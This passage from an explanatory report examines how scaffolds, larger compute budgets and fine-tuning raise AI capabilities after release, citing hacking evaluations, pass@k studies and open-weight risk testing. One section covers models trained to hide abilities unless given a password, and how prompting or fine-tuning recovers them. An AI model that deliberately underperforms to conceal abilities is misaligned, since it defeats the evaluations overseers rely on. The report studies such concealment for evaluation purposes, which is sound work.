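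This does not always happen. *MLExpert* (2026) trained a model to write scaffolds for GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. The trained model experimented on all 30 problems from the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the resulting scaffold was then tested unchanged on the papers from 2023, 2024 and 2026. The scaffold was more accurate than taking the most common of five answers, and it called GPT-4.1 nano fewer times. The other years' problems are of the same type, so this is good evidence that the scaffold did not rely on memorised answers, but weak evidence that it would help in other subjects.

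In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rules out scaffolds that were built to solve his benchmark or that include knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use. This rule is sensible for comparing models but too strict for judging danger, because an attacker can build a scaffold for one particular target, and a gain that works only there may be all the attacker needs.

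Finally, some scaffolds supply knowledge that the model lacks. In the text-classification experiments, the improved scaffold searched a store of labelled examples for those most relevant to each new case, and the model could answer the *Blow Out* question only when it saw the right passage. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) points out that Meta-Harness relies on a strong outside model, such as the one in Claude Code, to write a scaffold for a different model. The stronger model's understanding of the task can end up in the instructions and code it writes. Part of the gain then comes from the stronger model, just as part of the gain from a detailed prompt comes from the expert who wrote it.

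The size of later gains is harder to foresee because a tester can search for improvements using only the models available at the time. An automatic search before release will probably find many of the improvements that people would otherwise have discovered by hand. But a year later, someone can use a more capable model to run the same search on the old one, and nobody can prevent this if the old model's weights are open.

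## How much more a model can do with a larger computing budget

Improving a scaffold takes ideas from a person or a newer model, but anyone can increase test-time compute, the computation a model does while someone is using it, just by paying for more. On AppWorld, the simulated phone applications described earlier, a higher reasoning-effort setting let a model solve about as many of the hard tasks as a better scaffold did. Testers usually limit this computation to keep their tests affordable and their results comparable, so a user who later pays for more can get results that the test never showed, even with the same model and tools.

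### One long attempt or many short ones

Suppose an agent has to break into a test server. With 1 million tokens, it finds a vulnerable program and writes a script to attack it, but the script fails just as the budget runs out. With 5 million tokens, it can read the error message and rewrite the script for the correct version of the program. Five separate attempts of 1 million tokens each would use the same amount of computation but might all end with a failed script.

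Success on other tasks depends more on whether the model happens to start with the right approach. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of doing so and succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9ᵏ, or 65% for ten attempts. One long attempt may do worse because the model can get stuck on its first idea. But many attempts help only if someone can tell which succeeded.

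McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared spending a fixed number of tokens on one attempt with splitting the same number across ten. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects, ten attempts raised the success rate from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they raised it only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and the three newest models did slightly worse with ten attempts than with one. Ten attempts overtook one at a total budget of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at about 9 million on FrontierMath, because short attempts ended before the model had got far enough.

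Long attempts also bring diminishing returns. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, and all of them kept finding better solutions throughout. It measured progress with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means winning ten times as often as losing. A system that makes independent attempts and keeps the best one gains exactly 400 points each time its budget grows tenfold, because it has ten times as many chances to produce the winning answer. The agents could beat that rate for a while by building on their earlier work, but eventually fell below it. Past that point, a user would probably gain more by starting again than by letting the same attempt continue.

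### Why a capped score is a lower bound

A tester can record how many tokens each attempt used before it succeeded, then plot the share of attempts that succeeded within each token budget. Suppose 30 out of 100 attempts succeed within 1 million tokens, 40 within 3 million and 50 within 10 million. A test that stops every attempt at 1 million tokens would give a score of 30%, counting as failures the 20 attempts that would have succeeded by 10 million. If the curve is still rising at the cap, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do with the same set-up and more tokens.

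A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, though the limit may come from the set-up rather than the model. A time limit can cut an agent's progress short, as can poor memory handling, which happened on ARC-AGI-3. McFadyen and colleagues called a curve flat if its slope near the cap was less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On a set of 71 hacking tasks, none of the ten models they examined had a flat curve at 50 million tokens.

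These curves can also overstate how much a larger budget helps an ordinary user, because an attempt counts as a success once the model has submitted a right answer, even if it then submits a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most of their benchmarks. A hacker can usually find out which of several answers is right by trying them, but someone who asks a medical question may not know which to believe.

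### The hacking tests with Irregular

In March 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a security firm, published the first of two studies of this effect, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used software that summarised long records of earlier work.

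The recent models gained more than older ones from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million, already a generous limit, would have concluded that the models couldn't solve these tasks.

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, gaining another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

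Even so, individual attempts were cheap. An attempt with AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's average cost per attempt ranged from under $1 for easier tasks to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest.

Irregular also proposed measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose 20 attempts at $1 each produce one success, 20 at $4 produce six, and 20 at $10 produce seven. The cost per success falls from $20 to about $13, then rises to about $29, because most of the extra money pays for attempts that were already failing. Both organisations saw the cost per success fall and then rise on their harder tasks. An attacker who wants value for money would choose the middle budget, but a tester who wants to know the most a model can do has to spend more.

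The study covered only hacking, and its samples were too small to measure the success rates precisely. AISI also could not separate the models' contribution from that of the software around them, although newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of scaffold.

### Other kinds of work

AISI's second study extended the method to programming, mathematics, academic questions and medicine. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five public benchmarks. The models attempted each task ten times with the same simple scaffold, and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, the model received feedback after each submission on whether its answer was right (or, in medicine, its score), while in the other half it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved.

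The table shows how much the average score rose when they went beyond the largest budget typical of published tests.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Typical published budget, in tokens | Budget in the study, in tokens | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Working from a command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changing real software | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
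| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | Conversations about health | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains in programming are consistent with the rise of about 25% on the two programming benchmarks that AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an overview of the same research, reports. The overview starts from 1 million tokens, and most of the improvement came before the budget reached the top of the range that published tests already use. Testers would therefore have missed a large gain if their budget was small, but almost nothing if it was at the top of that range. Similarly, METR found that Claude Code's time horizon hardly changed when its budget rose from 8 million to 32 million tokens.

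The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam were much larger on average but varied widely between models. The FrontierMath figure is also less certain because the study used only 12 of its problems, so each problem counts for about 8 percentage points.

On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack. McFadyen and colleagues add that the models may have lacked the necessary medical knowledge, the grading model may have failed to reward better answers, or the scaffold may not have suited the task. However, when the researchers divided the budget into ten attempts and counted only the best, the share of cases with an above-median answer rose from 50% to 78%, though a patient would still have to know which answer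 was best.

Repeated submissions on Humanity's Last Exam added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether its answers were right, compared with 9.3 when it did not. The danger of a larger budget therefore depends partly on how quickly a user can check the results. A hacker may know within seconds whether an attack has worked, whereas someone trying to make a biological weapon might need a long experiment to check one piece of advice.

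Even within computer security, a larger budget can help with some tasks more than others. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared Cybench, a set of attack tasks, with BOTS v1, a test of defensive work. Spending more raised scores on Cybench, but on BOTS v1 Claude Opus 4.8 earned most of its points for under $0.80 per question, and further spending brought no meaningful improvement. Two benchmarks do not prove that attackers always benefit more.

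MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, is more sceptical. Its paper *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* argues that returns diminish and that performance levels off after a certain number of tokens. The evidence is a chart of many models' scores against the tokens they used, with a trend line through the ten best in each range. Because the chart compares different models, it cannot show where any one model's performance would level off. The AISI studies gave the same model more tokens and found that performance levelled off in some kinds of work and kept improving in others. MIRI and AISI agree that each further gain takes more computing than the one before.

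### Longer tasks and newer models

The tasks a model fails because a test caps its tokens tend to be the longest. For 289 programming and hacking tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any model had used to complete each task. One-minute tasks took thousands of tokens and one-hour tasks took millions, and AISI estimates that week-long tasks take billions. Individual tasks varied a lot around this trend.

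Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons a model may use more computation. It may need longer to do the same job, or it may have a bigger job to do. An agent that uses 30 million tokens to do 20 hours of human work is not necessarily inefficient. The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a corporate network mentioned earlier, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A test with a lower token limit would have recorded only failures, even for models capable of completing the attack.

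Newer models gain more from a large budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest of the six models stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of the others. In AISI's hacking tests, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's 80% time horizon (the length of task it completes four times out of five) from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models mainly solve harder tasks and succeed more consistently, and only sometimes use fewer tokens. On roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, however, newer models did worse than their predecessors.

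This affects safety margins, the gaps developers leave between the capability level at which they take precautions and the level they consider dangerous. A developer might find that a larger budget added 5 points to an old model's score, and so allow 5 points for the next model. If the next model gains 15 points from the same budget, the margin will be too small, however carefully the developer measured the old model's gain.

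The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents...* reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one.

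### How many months of progress a larger budget buys

For the most capable models, AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI does not convert this into months of progress, but its figures allow a rough calculation. The horizon becomes seven times as long, and

log₂(14 / 2) ≈ 2.8,

so it doubles 2.8 times. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives an earlier trend, measured with 2.5 million tokens, of one doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate,

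2.8 × 4.7 ≈ 13 months.

A twentyfold increase in budget therefore improved performance as much as 13 months of new models. This is slightly more than the 6 to 12 months that a sceptical commenter guessed in the discussion of *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*. The faster trend for recent models, a doubling every 67 to 91 days, reduces the estimate to 6 to 8 months. The two estimates broadly support the commenter's guess.

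AISI's attempts with 50 million tokens cost $10 on average, much less than a security expert would charge for a day's work. This does not support the commenter's view that such a gain would be too expensive for most purposes.

The 13-month estimate is also uncertain because AISI's hacking tasks are too short to measure the best models well. The longest takes a person 12 hours, so a horizon of 14 hours is longer than any task in the test, and only six tasks take 8 hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. The same calculation would give 11 months if the horizon with the larger budget were really 10 hours, and nearly 16 months if it were 20 hours.

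The size of the gain also depends on the starting budget. AISI chose 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time and said that this understates what models can do. Some of the 13 months therefore comes from removing a limit that many users would never have set, and starting from a more realistic budget would give a smaller gain.

### A surprise or a poor measurement

Testers can try a larger budget before release, unlike a technique that hasn't been invented yet. At AISI's average of $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of the 71 hacking tasks would cost about $3,600. A leading model costs tens of millions of dollars to train, so a developer that doesn't measure how performance rises with budget can't reasonably call the later gain unforeseeable.

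Testing costs more when it has to cover many subjects, models and versions. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* points out that reasoning models do better the more people spend on running them, while any given level of performance quickly becomes cheaper. Longer tasks also require larger budgets. On MirrorCode, in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one model used up to 1 billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks. At the highest price in AISI's first study, that would cost up to about $1,200 per attempt. A developer can afford this, but a small outside group that needs hundreds of attempts may not be able to.

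People who rely on published results often cannot tell whether a score came from a tight computing budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that 42 of the 61 sources they examined, which included developers' reports and leaderboards, gave no token limit.

AISI now tests models with several computing budgets and is trying to find a "minimum informative budget", the point at which extra computation no longer lets a model solve new tasks. On the hacking tasks, 50 million tokens were not enough to reach that point, as every model was still improving. When testers can't afford to go further, they must estimate performance at larger budgets from cheaper runs. They know the direction of the trend, but the size of any further gain could still surprise them.

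### When the unrealistic budget becomes affordable

A tester may leave out a very large computing budget because nobody would realistically spend that much, but falling prices can soon make that judgement out of date. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question, about 1/725 of the price.

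*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) bases the estimate on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost of reaching a given score fell fastest soon after models first reached it, by 75-fold a year, and the decline had slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmark costs are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. Other estimates vary widely, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual declines of 3.23-fold for one mathematics test and 24.5-fold for another.

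Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* uses the same trend to argue that test-time compute will not remain a heavy expense. Users pay for it with every use, but the price of a given capability falls quickly. If a dangerous task costs $10,000 when a model is released, a 13-fold annual decline would bring the cost down to about $770 after one year and $59 after two.

However, the 13-fold figure includes the arrival of newer models. The 725-fold price drop came from GPT-5.6 Luna replacing o3 as the cheapest way to reach that score, so it doesn't show how much cheaper o3 itself became to run. Roodman and Bye's comparison with other technologies implies that the price of computing alone falls by only about a third a year. At that rate, the price of giving an unchanged model twenty times as much computing would take about seven years to fall to the original budget, compared with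 14 months at the 13-fold rate. Better software for running the old model could make this happen sooner.

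## Whether fine-tuning reveals abilities or creates them

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, whereas giving it more tokens does not. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model until it can write working scripts for an obscure accounting program, a task the released version failed in every test. The released version may have learned the scripting language in training but usually broken one rule of its grammar. In that case, more thorough testing at release would have turned up an occasional working script. But if the training text didn't include the program's manual, the company's examples had to supply the language, and no test of the original weights could have found the skill.

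If fine-tuning only brings out dangerous skills that a model already has, a developer can estimate the later gain by testing the model harder before release. The gain from adding new skills depends on data and effort that somebody else supplies later, which the developer has to guess.

### Abilities within reach

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose that further training elicits an ability if it makes the model more reliable at producing behaviour it was already capable of, and creates one if it widens the range of behaviour the model can produce in practice, within a limited number of attempts. The limit is necessary because a language model gives almost every string of tokens some probability, however tiny, so with unlimited attempts even a very poor model would eventually write a correct proof by accident.

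People often describe learning from examples as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery. Li and Liu reject this division, since examples from a stronger model can teach a weaker one something new, while reinforcement learning may only make a rare answer common. They show this for the usual kind of reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, each answer's new probability is proportional to

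old probability × exp(reward / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model gives only two answers to a question, the wrong one 1,000 times as often as the right one, and only the right one earns a reward of 1. With β at 0.2, training multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 150, so the wrong answer is still nearly seven times as common. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000, and the model is now right 96% of the time. The score has leapt from almost nothing, yet the model could give the right answer from the start. An answer that began with a probability of zero would have stayed there.

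Some behaviour lies behind what Li and Liu call a barrier because it requires a long series of steps that are each unlikely, as in a long proof or a task with many tools. Raising the probability of whole answers does little if the model almost never completes one. Training then needs outside help, such as rewards for intermediate steps or a search that saves promising partial attempts. If the task depends on facts the model has never seen, someone has to provide them.

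By this criterion, the same fine-tuning can count as elicitation for a tester who can make 10,000 attempts and as creation for one who can make only ten. The criterion suits the question of foreseeability, which also depends on how hard the testers looked, though it may seem unsatisfactory as a theory of what a model "knows".

### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers measure reach with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

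pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a task once in 1,000 tries on average has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 tries, but only a 1% chance in ten tries.

| Average success rate | 1 attempt | 64 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 47% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 6% | 23% | 63% |
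| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 10% |

Researchers compare pass@k before and after training to test whether training revealed an ability or created it. If training only makes existing successes more frequent, the trained model leads at small k and the original catches up as k grows, whereas the original stays behind if training has created an ability. A score from single attempts can't distinguish these cases, so METR's finding that OpenAI's training raised GPT-4 from 5% to 30% could reflect either.

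### Base models that catch up

Most of the dispute concerns reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the originals caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and usually overtook them. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

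| Training steps | Solved on a single attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the single-attempt score but slightly reduced the range of problems the model could solve at all. With repeated attempts, the original model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. A version trained by another group solved 19, all among those 23.

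A model can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and this becomes more likely over hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning on the problems that were solved least often. In a set of school mathematics problems, the original model solved 25 only rarely, and for 24 of those, at least one attempt used correct reasoning. The results followed the same pattern on programming tasks, where it is nearly impossible to guess a program that passes every test.

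Later work has repeated parts of this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 school problems that a small model got right only after training. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training a 14-billion-parameter model raised its single-attempt score by 2.1 percentage points but lowered the share of problems it solved within 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. The paper's explanation is that training concentrates the model on fewer ways of answering.

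If this pattern were general, developers could easily set an upper limit on what later reinforcement learning would add. For example, sampling Qwen2.5-7B 256 times per problem before training would have given a limit of 69%. The trained model stayed well below that, reaching 28% on a single attempt.

But Yue and colleagues found that it does not hold for distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed clearly ahead of the original model at every number of attempts. An outsider with an open-weight model can also use distillation, and every new release adds to the supply of stronger models to learn from.

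### Training that extends a model's reach

Reinforcement learning has no successes to reinforce if a model fails every time. GRPO, the algorithm commonly used, favours attempts that score above the average for a group of attempts at the same problem, so if they all fail, the weights don't change. Several teams have found ways around this.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a model that had never solved a task of finding paths through a network. Adding easier versions of the task to the training set worked without any change to the algorithm, while several more elaborate training methods failed.

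The clearest case comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adapted puzzles from an old computer game about building robot factories and invented a new programming language for the solutions, so the model could not have seen either in pretraining. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each, and ordinary training did not help. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, and after this warm-up rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 further steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate suddenly rose to almost 100%.

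This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can create an ability, though a narrow one. In related tests on simulating bouncing balls, trained models coped with harder versions and with combinations of skills they had practised, but did badly when a problem needed a new kind of solution. The long flat stretch in training also makes the gain harder to foresee, because anyone who had stopped after 400 steps would have concluded that the model couldn't learn the puzzles.

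In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models in three rounds. In each round, they found problems at the edge of a model's ability, gave it a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and continued with reinforcement learning. Before training, there were 538 cases in which a model failed to solve a competition problem in 256 attempts. After training, the models solved 226 of these cases but no longer solved 38 others that they had solved before. Ordinary reinforcement learning left the average share of problems solved within 256 attempts almost unchanged.

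Some of the apparently new ability may have existed before the extra training and been missed by the tests. One of the five models, a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters, solved only 16.7% of the 2024 AIME problems before that training, even with 256 attempts at each. DeepSeek, using its own settings, had reported about 86% for the same model on single attempts. The researchers' set-up must have badly limited the model's performance, so its failures there are weak evidence that it lacked the ability.

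Much longer training has had a smaller effect than its supporters hoped. NVIDIA's ProRL models had unusually long reinforcement learning, and their makers reported that it extended what the models could solve. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had helped make the models, retested them in *The Invisible Leash?* with up to 16,384 attempts per question. The second version solved 48 questions that the model it was trained from never did, but failed on 175 that the earlier model could solve. On a puzzle about colouring networks, training raised the single-attempt score from 12% to 96%, yet both models solved every puzzle with 2,048 attempts. On a few other puzzles, the trained model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested.

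Agents that use tools might gain more, since an agent can use what one search finds to decide on the next. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions that needed two searches, the second depending on the first. With 64 attempts, the trained agent solved five of 100 questions that the original missed, and missed one that the original solved. These numbers are too small to establish that training expanded what the agent can do, as the researchers claim. On mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, each model solved three that the other missed, so differences of this size can arise by chance.

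*KARL* (2026) provides firmer evidence from a larger search agent. The trained agent did better with two attempts than the original model did with sixteen, and 37.2% of the questions that the original had failed sixteen times became at least partly solvable. Those questions were not used in training, so the agent had not simply memorised their answers. However, sixteen failures do not show that the original was unable to solve a question, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail sixteen times in a row 44% of the time.

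These results count against the claim that reinforcement learning only reveals abilities a model already has. They also show that creating an ability usually takes something extra, such as partial credit, easier practice problems or a teacher. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that learning to combine skills also takes something extra. Its model, which already had the separate skills, learned to solve chains of three to five algebra problems only if earlier training had included some two-problem chains. An earlier study found that reinforcement learning could teach such combinations without this preparation, and the disagreement is unresolved.

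### When a failed attempt at training means little

The answer can also depend on the amount of training. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) built puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only another tool will work. After two failures with the key, switching tools is more likely to work than trying the key again. The researchers trained tiny models on 9 million games and varied exactly how often the games showed this switch.

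When the switch appeared in one of every 23 such decisions, 9 of 10 training runs with small groups of attempts learned it. When it appeared in at most one in 232, none of 90 runs learned it, and training made the switch rarer. The researchers then gave the models at the 1-in-232 level four or eight times as much training, and 15 of 20 runs learned it. Whether a run learned the switch depended on how many groups of attempts would contain at least one successful switch. A run had an even chance of learning it when the expected number of such groups was about 35, and the researchers could calculate this number before training began.

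Most runs learned the switch for all nine kinds of obstacle or for none, and near the threshold, identical set-ups could produce either outcome. The figure of 35 applies only to these toy models, but the general result suggests that developers who fine-tune a model once and see no dangerous ability can't conclude that nobody else will get one. An outsider with more luck, or several times the budget, might succeed with the same weights.

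### What pass@k cannot show

Even after 256 failures in a row, a tester can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 1.2%. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats the question as one about limited computing, and counts how many problems a model solves within a large but fixed number of attempts. A model trained with the paper's new method solved three problems that neither the original model nor an ordinarily trained one had solved, though one of those two might have solved them with more attempts.

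The measure also depends on the prompt and other settings. Yue and colleagues gave their original models no worked examples, to keep the comparison fair. Someone trying to find the limit of a model's abilities would include examples, and might find that the model could do more.

Revealed and created abilities are harder to tell apart on long tasks. Suppose a model gets each step of a 40-step task right 80% of the time. It will complete the task about once in 7,500 attempts, so a tester who runs it 1,000 times will probably see no success. Fine-tuning that raises the success rate for each step to 98% lets the model complete the task 45% of the time. By pass@1,000 this looks like a new ability, though the model could already do every step.

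Pass@k also doesn't measure usefulness. Fine-tuning that makes a model give the right answer first is very useful in practice to someone who can't easily check every answer, even if the model has learned nothing new.

Nearly all of these studies used mathematics, puzzles, programming or factual searches, where a computer can check thousands of answers. They do not show how often fine-tuning creates abilities in areas such as biology, where checking answers is slow.

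### Abilities hidden on purpose

When a model fails a test, researchers usually can't tell whether it lacks the ability or just isn't showing it. Some have therefore built models whose abilities they know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. They then tested whether they could recover the full ability without the password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough, and it often brought back other hidden skills that the demonstrations did not cover. Reinforcement learning often worked too, but the researchers warned that recovery could be unreliable when nobody could supply good demonstrations.

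*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting on models whose hidden abilities were harder to recover. Prompting recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the most resistant model. A developer that tests a model only by prompting may therefore miss abilities that a later user could bring out by fine-tuning.

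According to *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), prompting and further training easily recovered abilities from the earlier models, so these successes may be due more to poor hiding than to effective methods. The paper presents models that resist both methods better. Researchers also have to check that such a model still has the ability, since training meant to hide a skill can destroy it.

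The experiments also differ from the ordinary case because researchers trained these models to conceal a skill the models had already demonstrated. An ability that pretraining left half-formed may be harder to bring out, because no version of the model has used it well.

### Fine-tuning an open-weight model before release

A developer can try to anticipate how outsiders might make its model more dangerous by fine-tuning the model that way itself. OpenAI did this before publishing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting versions performed worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company rated below "High", the danger level in its safety policy that it was testing for. Compared with other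 open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and agreed that the larger model had not reached "High" in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

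This is a much better test than prompting the released version, because it covers abilities that fine-tuning might create as well as those it might reveal. OpenAI also had more expertise and better training software than most outsiders. But the result is only a lower bound on what fine-tuning can do, since it reflects the data and methods that one company used in 2025. Outsiders can later train on the outputs of stronger models, and access controls on those models may not fully prevent this. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (January 2026) found that even the outputs of a model with safeguards can help make an open-weight model more dangerous.

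Another approach is to leave dangerous material out of training, so that an outsider has to supply it. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with cyberattack material for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Even without the material, the model was far better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33%, probably because much of the skill comes from general programming ability. Others can try to restore the lost 9.5 points by fine-tuning.

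## Whether the gains depend on scale and can be forecast

If developers could forecast how much later techniques will add to a model, they could allow for the gain at release without listing those techniques. Such a forecast has to take scale into account, because a technique that greatly improves one model can do nothing for another, and the difference often depends on how large and how well trained the model is.

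### A technique that small models could not use

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed models eight solved examples before each question. In one version the examples gave only the answers, and in the other they also included the reasoning. The table shows some results on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Parameters | Examples with answers only | Examples with reasoning |
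|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, which made their answers worse than when they answered directly. The researchers put the threshold for reasoning to help at about 100 billion parameters, though PaLM's score had already tripled at 62 billion. In their survey of emergent abilities, Wei and colleagues put it at about 10²³ operations of training compute. They count a technique itself as emergent if it has no effect or does harm below some scale.

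Steady improvement on single steps is enough to produce such a threshold and turn a harmful technique into a very useful one. Suppose a problem takes four steps, and a model that writes them out gets each one right with probability q, so it reaches the right answer with probability q⁴. If q is 40%, the model succeeds 2.6% of the time, which is worse than answering at once if it gets 4% of such problems right that way. If q is 60%, the model that writes out the steps succeeds 13% of the time, and if q is 85%, it succeeds 52% of the time.

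This explanation holds only if the content of the steps matters, and an experiment by Wei and colleagues suggests that it does. They had large models write a row of dots in place of the reasoning, which gave the models extra computation but no intermediate results. Scores were about the same as with no reasoning.

The researchers concluded that nobody could have predicted the technique's success just by extrapolating from small models, since it made most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters worse. Developers now train models with 4 billion parameters to reason at length, so the threshold of 100 billion parameters reflects the training methods of 2022 more than a fixed requirement.

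### Fine-tuning moves the threshold

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, asked whether a developer whose models all score at chance on a task can predict how much better a model must get before it starts to succeed. They found that fine-tuning on the task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data makes it appear in even weaker ones.

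They describe a model's score on a task as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

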